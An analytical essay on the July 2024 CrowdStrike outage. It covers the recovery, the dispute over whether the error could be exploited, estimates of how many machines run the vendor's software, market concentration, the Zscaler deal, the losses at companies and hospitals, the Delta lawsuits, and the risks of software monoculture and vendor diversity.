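On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced automated repair, and by 23 July it had added the faulty file to its cloud service's list of known malicious files. A crashing machine with a good enough network connection could then recover without manual repair. CrowdStrike turned this on for most customers, but those on its government cloud services had to ask for it. Meyers told the committee that most of the recovery came after the company deployed automated techniques.

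Criminals exploited the outage, and CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) directed readers to reports of their activity. CrowdStrike's own list of these attacks included a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update, both of which installed information-stealing software. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) urged extreme caution with unofficial fixes. People searching for help were easy targets because the genuine repair also involved deleting system files by following instructions from the internet.

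By 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete. But the figure probably overstates the share of crashed machines that were working again, because it counts all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. For example, if 200 of 1,000 machines crash and 190 of them recover, 99% of all the machines are online but only 95% of the crashed ones are working again.

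CrowdStrike also stopped sending customers new channel files for almost three weeks after the failure while it changed its testing and release process. It set 7 August as the date to resume. Its sensors continued to work with the rules they already had.

### Could an attacker have used the error to take control?

A programming error that crashes the kernel may also let attackers run their own instructions with full authority over the machine, if they can choose what the faulty code reads or writes. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Dismisses Claims of Exploitability in Falcon Sensor Bug* reports that Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, argued that the CrowdStrike error met the conditions for such an attack.

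Qihoo 360 conceded that an attacker did not seem to control the memory directly. But it argued that a skilled attacker could take over the kernel's memory by using the part of the driver that processes rules. It described this part as a small virtual machine, a program that carries out instructions written for it, and said that it was Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle perform any computation. As a precedent, it cited Duqu, malware that had exploited a similar engine in the Windows code for displaying fonts.

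CrowdStrike replied that the error only allowed reading memory. It argued that even an attacker who fully controlled the value the interpreter read would gain nothing, because the sensor only compares that value with a text pattern. The company had traced the code from that point and found no way to write to memory or take control of the program. It also rejected the comparison with font software, because its engine runs a fixed sequence of text comparisons and cannot change its own instructions, reserve new memory or do general arithmetic.

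CrowdStrike added that attackers would struggle to get a malicious channel file onto a machine. The sensor downloads these files only over a connection verified as CrowdStrike's. It then checks each file against a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The files are stored in a folder that only administrators can modify, and the driver raises an alert if anyone tries to change them outside the normal update process.

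CrowdStrike's argument is stronger because it addresses what happens after the faulty read, while Qihoo 360, in the passages SecurityWeek quotes, asserts that an attack is possible without showing one. CrowdStrike also had the source code. Both companies sell security software, so neither was neutral, and CrowdStrike hired the two outside firms that reviewed its findings. Microsoft confirmed the invalid read but did not trace how the file had led to it, so its analysis does not settle the dispute.

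The protections around channel files are meant to stop outsiders. The sensor gets both the file and its hash from CrowdStrike's cloud, so an intruder who controlled that service could presumably supply a file with a matching hash. If there were another error like this one, the intruder could then use it to crash machines on purpose. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us", a remark Green quoted at the hearing.

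The remark is fair as a warning about disabling machines, since CrowdStrike disabled millions by accident with a file that was available for little more than an hour. The incident does not show that machines could be directed in the same way. The July file did not make any machine run an attacker's command, install a program or send out data, and if CrowdStrike's analysis is right, the error behind the crashes could not have been used to do any of these.

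## Estimating how many machines run one vendor's software

The 8.5 million machines that crashed in July 2024 were only some of those running CrowdStrike's software. CrowdStrike can evidently count the rest, since it reported its recovery as a percentage of the Windows sensors normally online, but it did not give the number of sensors. Outsiders have to estimate the installed base from sales figures, customer counts and data from the crash.

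### Market share by revenue

The most widely quoted figures come from IDC and Gartner, which sell research on technology markets. IDC's *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022* (Suby, 2023) gives Microsoft 22.4% of what IDC calls modern endpoint security in 2022, and CrowdStrike 17.8%. Microsoft has since publicised its share in the same IDC series, 25.8% in 2023 and 28.6% in 2024.

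These are shares of revenue. IDC works out each vendor's revenue from company accounts, interviews with vendors and surveys of customers, and fills the gaps by modelling. *Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Shares, July 2021–June 2022* (Suby, 2023), an earlier IDC report, defines the market as software that protects PCs, laptops, phones and tablets. IDC also counts revenue from a vendor's own analysts' services if they are sold in the same contract as the software, and the whole price of a package that includes extras such as encryption or software updates.

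IDC measures server security as a separate market, and the ranking there is very different.

| Share of revenue in 2022, according to IDC | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Trend Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs and mobile devices | 22.4% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| Servers | 6.3% | 5.4% | 15.1% |
| Both together | 18.9% | 15.1% | 7.6% |

Trend Micro, a minor vendor in PC security, led in server security, where CrowdStrike came fifth. Only about 8% of CrowdStrike's revenue from PC and server security came from servers. Servers may make up a different share of its machines, because the price per machine could differ between servers and PCs.

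The two IDC reports also differ on which vendor led. In the year to June 2022, CrowdStrike led Microsoft by 17.7% to 16.4%, but in calendar year 2022 Microsoft led by more than four points. The two periods share six months, so the change was large and fast. Suby attributes Microsoft's rise mostly to new ways of selling Defender for Endpoint. In January 2022, for example, Microsoft added a basic version at no extra charge to Microsoft 365 E3, a subscription many organisations already had.

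A customer who switched to Defender under that arrangement added machines to Microsoft's installed base without paying Microsoft more. IDC then had to decide how much of the subscription price to credit to endpoint security. Part of Microsoft's jump may therefore come from how IDC divided the bundle's price, and the rest from machines Microsoft gained.

Gartner's figures are even harder to reconcile. MSSP Alert's *Gartner Magic Quadrant Names Microsoft, SentinelOne Among EPP Leaders* (2024) put Microsoft's share at 40.2% and CrowdStrike's at 14.2%. IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market* (2026) reported that Gartner gave the two companies about 40% between them.

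If both reports used the same measure, the two largest vendors lost about a quarter of their combined share in two years. That is hard to believe, since IDC reported that Microsoft gained share in 2024. Gartner more likely changed its measure. Counting machines instead of revenue would explain Microsoft's high figure in 2024, but this is a guess, because MSSP Alert does not specify the measure.

Gartner's 2024 figure for Microsoft's share is 14 percentage points above IDC's figure for 2023, a difference as large as the entire share Gartner gave CrowdStrike.

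### From revenue to machines

Revenue would give the installed base if the average price were known:

N = R / p

Dividing a vendor's yearly revenue from endpoint security by the average amount it receives per machine per year gives an estimate of how many machines run its software. IDC put CrowdStrike's 2022 revenue from PCs, mobile devices and servers at $1.98 billion. That would be about 10 million machines at an average of $200 each, 20 million at $100, or 40 million at $50. These prices are only examples, but they show that the number of machines would be very uncertain even if the revenue figure were exact.

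The average price also changes over time. CrowdStrike sells its product in modules, each of which adds a function such as identity protection or vulnerability management. It offers 33 modules, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). They all work with the same sensor, so a customer can buy more modules without installing the software on more machines.

The share of CrowdStrike's subscription customers with six or more modules rose from 24% in January 2021 to 39% in January 2023. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its quarterly results that the share had reached 51% by July 2026. Some of CrowdStrike's revenue growth therefore came from machines that already ran its sensor.

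Investors also watch the net retention rate, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. CrowdStrike's was 115% in January 2026, meaning those customers were spending 15% more overall, even after accounting for any who left or cut back. They could have added modules, machines or both.

SentinelOne, a smaller American competitor, has simpler pricing. According to its *Form 10-K* (2026), it charges for each endpoint agent, which generally means one charge per endpoint, server or virtual machine. An outsider still cannot estimate the number of machines by dividing revenue by a single price, because the company sells five tiers of protection, as well as products that analyse security records or control how employees use AI.

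Exchange rates add a smaller error. IDC measures revenue in dollars, and the dollar rose in 2022, so sales made in other currencies converted to fewer dollars. The market grew 29.2% in dollars but would have grown 35.3% at constant exchange rates. A vendor with many customers outside the United States could have added machines that year and still lost market share.

### Why Microsoft is a special case

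Microsoft turns on Defender Antivirus by default in Windows, so a family that buys a laptop may be running it without having chosen it or paid for it separately. Figures for business spending on endpoint security exclude these machines.

Windows 11 alone runs on more than a billion devices, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026). Owners can replace Microsoft Defender with another product, so not all of these devices depend on it, but the number that do is probably far larger than any specialist vendor's installed base.

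Comparing that number with CrowdStrike's would be misleading, however. Defender Antivirus on a home laptop doesn't give any company's security staff a console for isolating the machine or running commands on it. Defender for Endpoint, the business product, has these functions only in some versions. The basic version that Microsoft added to its E3 subscription lacks the tools for detecting and responding to attacks that get past its initial defences. A useful count would separate these groups of machines, because Microsoft's security software has different powers over each.

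Microsoft can also change Windows itself through its ordinary updates, so a company that replaces Defender with CrowdStrike adds a vendor with deep access to its machines without removing Microsoft. The number of CrowdStrike sensors is a good measure of how many machines the company's endpoint software can affect, but the number of Defender installations understates Microsoft's reach, which includes every Windows machine that accepts its updates.

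Bundling and default installation also mean that Microsoft probably has more machines per dollar of endpoint revenue than CrowdStrike. IDC's revenue shares therefore probably understate the gap between the two companies' installed bases.

### Customers of different sizes

The two companies also grew from different parts of the market. CrowdStrike first sold to large, sophisticated companies and later to smaller ones. In 2022 Microsoft specifically targeted small businesses with Defender for Business, a product for organisations with up to 300 users.

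IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) found that vendors' shares vary with customer size and that no single vendor dominates. IDC divided customers into seven groups by the number of endpoints they protect, from fewer than 100 to more than 10,000.

One customer in IDC's largest size category has more endpoints than a hundred customers in its smallest category combined. A vendor that sells well to the largest companies can therefore have its software on a very large number of machines with only a modest number of customers.

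A vendor's overall market share can also understate how much one part of the economy relies on it. Suppose a vendor protects half the machines at companies that have more than 10,000, and almost none elsewhere. If those companies own a fifth of all business machines, the vendor's market share is only about 10%, but a bad update could disable half the machines at the largest companies.

### Customer counts

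CrowdStrike says that more than 88,000 organisations relied on it in January 2026. This figure is a poor guide to the number of machines, although it looks more reliable than a market share because it comes from the company's own records. An average of 100 machines with the sensor per organisation would give an installed base of 8.8 million, while an average of 500 would give 44 million.

The average number of machines per customer is hard to guess because customers differ so much. CrowdStrike reports that 25 of the 50 US states have standardised on its platform across their governments, and it offers free trials to small businesses. Some new customers install the sensor throughout the organisation, while others start with a few departments and may add more later, so an organisation in the count may have the sensor on only some of its computers.

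The customer count has probably also grown faster than the number of machines. CrowdStrike had 9,896 subscription customers in January 2021 and 23,019 in January 2023, according to Suby. The latest figure, from three years later, is more than 88,000, nearly four times as many. But it includes organisations that get CrowdStrike's software through a managed security service provider, a company that runs security for others, and the earlier figures may not have included them. Many of these organisations are probably small, since large companies can more easily afford their own security staff.

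SentinelOne publishes a narrower figure, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year, which was 1,715 in July 2026 (SentinelOne, 2026). If each spent exactly $100,000 on endpoint agents at an average of $50 per machine, each would have 2,000 machines, for a total of about 3.4 million. The real number could be higher, since some customers pay much more than the minimum, or lower, since some of the money goes on other products.

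Occasionally an event produces a direct count. In 2024, Kaspersky switched nearly one million American machines to UltraAV. This count is useful because it covers machines whose software a vendor actually changed remotely. But it includes only the American customers Kaspersky was giving up, not its worldwide installed base.

### Working back from the July 2024 failure

The CrowdStrike failure offers a way to estimate the installed base without knowing prices or customer sizes. This method depends on Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected. Microsoft said this was less than one percent of all Windows machines, so it must have believed there were more than 850 million in total. That total is consistent with its later figure of over a billion for Windows 11, but this doesn't verify the 8.5 million.

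Microsoft published its estimate of 8.5 million affected machines the day after the failure, without explaining its method. A week later it released a chart of crash reports linked to the CrowdStrike error and said the reports came from only some of those machines. Microsoft collects only a sample of crash reports, from customers who agree to send them.

Microsoft must therefore have scaled up from the reports or used other records as well. Scaling up can produce a large error if the assumed reporting rate is wrong. Suppose Microsoft had received reports from 1.7 million machines and assumed that one affected machine in five sends a report. Its estimate would have been 8.5 million. If the true rate were one in four, the number of affected machines would be 6.8 million, and if it were one in ten, 17 million. CrowdStrike's customers may well send fewer reports than other Windows users, since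 companies that spend heavily on security are often careful about sharing data. In that case, an estimate based on the usual rate would be too low.

If the estimate of 8.5 million disabled machines is about right, CrowdStrike's installed base was larger than that, because some machines with the sensor were switched off or running an older version. The formula N = D / (e × f), with D set to 8.5 million, shows how much larger.

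| Share that received the file (e) | Installed base if every recipient failed (f = 1) | Installed base if 80% failed (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 million | 11.8 million |
| 75% | 11.3 million | 14.2 million |
| 50% | 17 million | 21.3 million |
| 25% | 34 million | 42.5 million |
| 10% | 85 million | 106 million |

The value of f was probably close to one, because normal use could trigger the crash. Most of the uncertainty is in e.

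That share depended mainly on how many machines were online during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike replaced the file. In Europe it was early morning, with most offices still empty. Suppose that 40% of the machines were in the Americas, 35% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 25% in Asia and the Pacific. If 30%, 40% and 90% of them respectively were online, the share online across the world would be:

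(0.40 × 0.30) + (0.35 × 0.40) + (0.25 × 0.90) = 0.485

If all of those machines had a version of the sensor that could crash, e would be 0.485 and the installed base about 17.5 million. If a fifth of them had an older version, e would fall to 0.388 and the estimate would rise to about 22 million. These shares are invented, but someone with data on where CrowdStrike's customers are and when they use their computers could replace them with real ones.

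Even without such data, the extremes in the table look unlikely. An e of 90% would require almost every office computer in New York to have been online at midnight. An e of 10% would mean that nine in ten machines were offline or running an old version, even though it was a working afternoon in Sydney and many servers run all night. A value between 25% and 75% is more reasonable. If f is one, that range implies an installed base of roughly 11 to 34 million Windows machines in July 2024.

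CrowdStrike's recovery figures could narrow this range. By the end of 24 July, fewer than 3% of its Windows sensors were still offline. If the installed base was 17 million, that means fewer than 510,000 machines, or under 6% of those that had crashed. If it was 34 million, the share could have been as high as 12%.

A survey of affected companies could therefore help. If it found that a tenth of the crashed machines were still down on 24 July, that would be 850,000 machines. They would have to make up less than 3% of the installed base, so the installed base would be more than 28 million. The result would be approximate, because the number of sensors online also varies in normal weeks.

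The range of 11 to 34 million overlaps with the 10 to 40 million found by dividing CrowdStrike's 2022 revenue by a price of $50 to $200 per machine. The overlap only weakly supports the estimate, because the prices are assumptions and the revenue predates the 2024 failure and includes sales for Macs and Linux machines, which the failure did not affect. CrowdStrike has gained customers since 2024, so its installed base is probably larger today.

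The estimate from the failure is still better for CrowdStrike, because it starts from a count of machines and the limits on its main unknown are easy to reason about. This method requires a large failure and a published count of the machines involved. For a vendor that has never had such a failure, outsiders usually have only revenue and customer counts.

### Why an unconcentrated market can still contain a vendor with large reach

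Competition authorities measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares, in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large companies much more weight than small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

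If Microsoft and CrowdStrike split Gartner's 40% equally, they add 20² + 20², or 800 points. An unequal split would add more, such as 1,000 points at 30% and 10%. The other vendors add little because each has a small share. With IDC's 2022 shares for PCs and mobile devices, Microsoft and CrowdStrike add 819 points and all the others together add fewer than 200, for a total of about 1,000, which is well below the threshold.

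The result depends heavily on whose market-share figures go into the formula. With the Gartner shares that MSSP Alert reported in 2024, Microsoft adds 1,616 points and CrowdStrike 202, for a total of 1,818, which is above the threshold before counting any other vendor. Anyone using the index to argue that the market is or isn't concentrated should say which shares they used and what those shares measure.

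Competition authorities use the index to judge whether customers would have alternatives if a company raised its prices or let its product get worse. The index uses only percentages, so even with reliable shares it does not measure how many machines run a vendor's software. If every vendor's installed base doubled, the index would stay the same, but a faulty update from CrowdStrike could disable twice as many machines.

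Having alternatives also doesn't help much during a failure, because a company whose computers have crashed cannot switch vendors that morning. It may switch over the following months, and the prospect of losing customers gives vendors good reason to be careful, but switching is too slow to limit the damage from a particular update.

A market with many vendors offers some protection. Companies that used products other than CrowdStrike's kept working on 19 July 2024, and an attacker who broke into one vendor could not use its software to reach its rivals' customers. But one vendor in such a market can still have its software on tens of millions of machines.

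The number of major vendors may also be falling. The six largest increased their combined share of IDC's corporate market from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022. IDC's research director for endpoint protection, Mike Jude, calls consolidation "a critical path to efficiency and resilience". A security team with fewer products has less to learn and fewer gaps between them to watch. But when many customers choose the same few vendors, a mistake by one of them affects more machines at once.

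### The Zscaler purchase

On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's service sits between a company's users and their applications. It checks whether a person or program has permission to reach a resource, and can allow or block the connection. Zscaler says it handles more than 750 billion transactions a day and protects half of the Fortune 500.

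Endpoint market share would barely reflect the effects of a merger between CrowdStrike and Zscaler. When two companies with market shares a and b merge, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration rises by (a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab. If Zscaler's share of endpoint security is zero, the index does not rise. CrowdStrike's installed base would also stay the same on the day of the merger, because Zscaler's customers would not automatically receive CrowdStrike's sensor.

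CrowdStrike's reach would still grow considerably. It describes its sensor and Zscaler's network service as "the two most important control points". The companies already share more than 2,000 customers, and a single owner would control both what happens on those customers' machines and what the machines can connect to. About 8,000 other Zscaler customers do not currently buy from CrowdStrike. Their machines have no CrowdStrike sensor and would keep running if the network service made a mistake, but their employees could be cut off from the applications they need.

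The sensor and the network service are separate products, and the merger would not by itself give them the same update system, so one faulty file would not necessarily disable both. But CrowdStrike plans to combine their data and sell both products under a single contract, and an intruder inside the merged company might find a way into both. Customers who now buy from two independent companies, partly so that one can catch what the other misses, would lose some of that independence.

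CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, rejected the idea that customers should buy everything from his company. He told Otto (*CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, 2026) that other software makers could still build tools for its platform. Customers would keep some choice, but those tools would also depend on CrowdStrike's platform.

The purchase still needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders. The companies expect to complete it between August 2027 and January 2028, the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 financial year. CrowdStrike could then try to sell its sensor to the 8,000 new customers, and the purchase would not affect its installed base before then.

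## Weighing the machines by what depends on them

The July 2024 CrowdStrike failure crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines, yet it disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) also reported disruption at about three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks, although Gartner put CrowdStrike's market share at only about 15% in 2023.

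CrowdStrike sells to organisations rather than households, and its customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Fortune (2024). Many of the Windows machines that kept working were home computers, and when one breaks, few people outside the household notice.

Customers may also cluster by industry. The failure affected all six airlines in the Fortune 500, so stranded passengers could not switch to a large American airline that had escaped it. If each airline had an independent 60% chance of using CrowdStrike, all six would use it only about one time in 20. Airlines may have similar needs and make similar choices, or the failure may have reached some of them through a supplier.

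### What the largest companies lost

Parametrix (2024), which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.938 billion, followed by banks at $1.149 billion.

The losses had little to do with the size of each industry. Computer Weekly compared Parametrix's figures with yearly revenue. The six airlines lost $860 million on revenue of $187.1 billion, or about 0.46%. The 130 manufacturers lost $36 million on $3.4 trillion, or about 0.001%, so airlines lost more than 400 times as much per dollar of revenue. One likely reason is that a factory can often make up lost production later, while an airline can't sell seats on a plane that has already left.

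Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) explains that the company produced these figures with its own financial model, using records of past cloud outages and the service-status reports of about 6,000 technology companies. About 300 of those companies report an interruption on a normal working day, and 700 did on 19 July. Among the companies reporting interruptions, the share that called theirs critical rose from 18% to 39%. The report does not include the model's calculations, so outsiders cannot check how Parametrix converted interruptions into dollar figures.

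In the model, 124 of 499 companies were disrupted, about a quarter, which is far fewer than the number that used CrowdStrike. Some customers may have had the sensor on only a few Windows machines. Parametrix found that software companies were among the least affected and noted that they mostly run Linux on their cloud servers.

Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate covers only Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, and leaves out losses that spread from one company to others that relied on it. If the estimate is right, the worldwide cost was probably much higher. Parametrix, which sells protection against such losses, published the estimate five days after the failure.

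The $44 million average loss in Parametrix's press release covers only the 124 companies that Parametrix counted as disrupted, although the release describes it as "per Fortune 500 company". The total loss of $5.4 billion divided among 499 companies is less than $11 million each.

Insurance payouts would understate these losses. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of them, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies agree to bear much of a loss themselves and their policies have low limits. Fortune reported similar ranges from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the risk analysts CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion).

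### Hospital services that went offline

Money is a crude measure of harm in a hospital. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues measured which hospital services stopped responding. They already ran a system for detecting ransomware attacks on American hospitals, so they could compare 19 July with two weeks of normal readings.

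Every three hours, the system tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses and counted the replies. The researchers recorded a disruption if the count differed from the hospital's recent average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, the system also tested the connections through which outside software requests patient records. All the hospitals used records software from Epic.

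The researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of these, 460 were found only by the address scans, 206 only by the records check, and 93 by both. Failures in the records check averaged six a day in the two weeks before the outage and reached 128 on the day, so coincidence explains few of that day's failures.

Four researchers then visited the web addresses of 1,098 disrupted services and read the code of their pages to try to work out what each service did.

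| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Patient records, medical images, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, printers, bill payment |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, test systems |

The number of patient-care services may be too low, because the last group includes services that the researchers could not identify.

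Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, most (321) recovered within six hours, but 43 took more than two days. The paper describes these counts as services, but its percentages match the number of hospitals. The recovery times are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

The scans could detect only failures visible from the internet, so they would have missed crashes on a hospital's ward computers if its public servers stayed up. They could also have flagged a hospital whose staff still had access to records internally. Tully and colleagues inferred the cause of the failures from their timing and did not measure whether any patient came to harm. Their sample excluded hospitals that used other records software.

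At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew. An internet scan could not have produced that number, and the number alone does not show which ones doctors and nurses most needed.

### Why Delta took longer to recover

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* also reports more than 10,000 delayed Delta flights. These totals do not account for the size of each airline's schedule, and they include any flights that bad weather and other problems would have stopped anyway.

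Shepardson (2026) reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage* that the disruption affected 1.3 million Delta customers. Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to Gizmodo. The net loss of $500 million is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines. Either the other five lost relatively little or Parametrix's early estimate for airlines was too low.

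The same faulty file hit both airlines, so the difference must lie largely in what happened after the crash. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said his airline depended on Windows more than others did, according to Fortune (2024). CrowdStrike blamed Delta's "antiquated IT infrastructure" in a statement quoted by Security Management. Both explanations could be true, though the two companies are suing each other.

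The US Transportation Department investigated why Delta recovered so slowly, but closed the case in November 2025 without a penalty. Its public statement, not released until June 2026, covered refunds, baggage and help for disabled passengers but did not explain the slow recovery.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the case to continue, but news outlets disagreed about how much. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* said Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* said she had dismissed most of it, including claims of fraud by omission.

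Delta's most important surviving claim is gross negligence. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's own account of its testing makes that hard to deny, but Delta must still prove that the omission was gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any award to "single-digit-millions", which would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

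CrowdStrike's countersuit blames Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations. The two sides were still gathering evidence in Delta's case when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026, and both lawsuits remained unresolved in June. Passengers have also sued CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and they have appealed.

CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the failure, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. That is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses. CrowdStrike's figure leaves out any sales it lost, but it suggests that customers bore most of the cost. A vendor in that position has less financial reason to prevent a failure than the total damage would justify.

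### A weight for each machine

Comparing the reach of two vendors requires counting a hospital server as more than a laptop. A machine's rough weight depends on how many people need the service it supports, whether they have a substitute, and how long the repair takes.

W = P × (1 − s) × h

- W is the weight of the machine, in person-hours of lost service.
- P is the number of people who need the machine in a typical hour.
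- s is the share of that need that a substitute can meet, from zero to one.
- h is the number of hours until the machine works again, counting only hours when people need it.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Machine | P | s | h | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport check-in desk | 30 passengers | 0.8 (other desks, phones) | 6 | 36 |
| Hospital records server | 2,000 staff | 0.5 (paper records) | 10 | 10,000 |
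| Office laptop | 1 employee | 0.4 (phone, paper) | 16 | 9.6 |

With these inputs, the server weighs about as much as a thousand laptops, even though the laptop takes longer to repair.

The number of crashed machines is a poor measure of damage. At the health system Mass General Brigham, 45,000 computers crashed. If 20 of them had been servers like the one in the table and the rest ordinary laptops, the servers would have accounted for 200,000 lost person-hours and the laptops for about 432,000. Fewer than one machine in 2,000 would have caused almost a third of the loss. The total counts some people twice, since an employee whose laptop has crashed cannot use the records server anyway.

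A machine's job matters more than its type. A laptop used to assign airline crews to flights could matter more than many servers. A server that stores recovery keys may have few users on a normal day but many after a mass crash.

The formula's main weakness is that it gives every lost hour the same weight. An hour without a patient's allergy records could be fatal, while an hour in a check-in queue usually is not. An analyst could multiply W by a severity factor, but that factor is a moral judgement and should stay separate from the measured inputs so that readers who disagree can change it. Long failures may also do more harm per hour than short ones. After a day of cancellations, an airline's planes and crews are in the wrong cities, so the schedule remains disrupted after the computers recover.

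The value of s is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what else has failed. The check-in desk in the table has a low weight because passengers can use the desk next to it. If every desk at the airport runs the same endpoint agent and they all crash together, passengers can check in only on their phones, and s might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which would raise the weight of each desk from 36 to 162. A hundred desks failing on one morning would then mean 16,200 lost person-hours, compared with 3,600 if they failed at different times during a year.

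### Why uniform software fails all at once

Security researchers worried about simultaneous failure long before CrowdStrike existed. In 2003 Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers endangered security. Geer, chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake, lost his job after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

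The argument borrows the idea of a monoculture from farming. If a farmer plants a whole field with one variety, a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says that the group invented nothing and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997.

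The argument Geer and his colleagues made about operating systems fits endpoint agents at least as well. The machines that crashed in July 2024 belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals that had little in common except Windows and CrowdStrike's sensor. Running different versions of Windows didn't protect them, because they all ran the same sensor. An endpoint agent also receives new instructions many times a day, so its vendor can introduce a shared flaw much faster than an operating system's maker usually does.

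Uniformity also has advantages, mostly after a failure. When every machine has the same fault, one correction fixes them all, and technicians who have repaired one know how to repair the next. In July 2024, however, the crashed machines could not easily receive the correction.

A vendor can add some variety within a single product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomize where it places system code in memory, so that an attack relying on code being at a certain address would fail on most machines. This does little against a mistake like CrowdStrike's, because the sensor would look for a missing 21st item wherever Windows had placed the list. Protecting against that kind of mistake requires programs written by different people, or a staged release.

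### Splitting machines between two vendors

Suppose a company runs one vendor's endpoint agent on all its machines, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update disables them all. The company then moves half the machines to a second vendor, whose agent has the same 1% chance of disabling every machine it runs on, independent of the first.

| Result in one year | One vendor | Two vendors |
|---|---|---|
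| No machines fail | 99% | 98.01% |
| Half the machines fail | 0% | 1.98% |
| All the machines fail | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average share of machines lost | 1% | 1% |

The average loss does not change. The company is almost twice as likely to have some failure, but the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 because both vendors would have to fail in the same year. They are even less likely to fail on the same day.

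Real vendors are not fully independent. A flawed Windows update could break both products, and the vendors might use the same outside component or be attacked by the same intruder. If one in ten of each vendor's failures came from a shared cause that disabled both products, the chance of losing everything would be about 1 in 900. That is much worse than the 1 in 10,000 for fully independent vendors, but still far better than the 1 in 100 for a single vendor.

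Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how useful half the machines are without the other half. If an airport can check in 80% of its passengers with half its desks, losing half stops only a fifth as many check-ins as losing all of them. The average yearly loss then falls from 1% of a total shutdown to about 0.4%. But if a hospital put its records servers with one vendor and its laptops with the other, the yearly chance of staff being unable to read records would rise from 1% to 1.99%, because they need both and a failure at either vendor would stop them. A company should therefore divide each group of similar machines between the vendors, rather than give each vendor a different group.

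The first argument against splitting is the added expense and work. The company has to negotiate two contracts, possibly without the discount for a large order, and train its staff on two consoles. It also has to write every security policy twice and check that both versions do the same thing.

Splitting also gives the company more privileged code to defend. Each machine still runs one endpoint agent, but the company now relies on the drivers, cloud services and employees of two vendors. An intruder can get in through either vendor, and may then be able to reach the other half of the machines. Installing both products on every machine would be worse, since either one could then crash it.

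Using different vendors on different machines may also weaken detection. Suppose an intruder steals a password from a laptop and uses it to log in to a server. Each event might look harmless alone, but a vendor that monitors both machines can connect the two events. If the machines have different vendors, the company must combine the two sets of records itself, and staff may have to use two consoles to isolate both machines. However, an intruder who has learned to evade one product may not be able to evade the other.

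Many buyers seem to prefer a single vendor. CrowdStrike's new recurring revenue rose 58% in a year as customers moved more of their security to its platform, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Using one vendor is reasonable for ordinary office laptops, where a second would add cost but little protection. Splitting between vendors makes more sense for a few heavily weighted machines that can stand in for one another, such as a records server and its backup.

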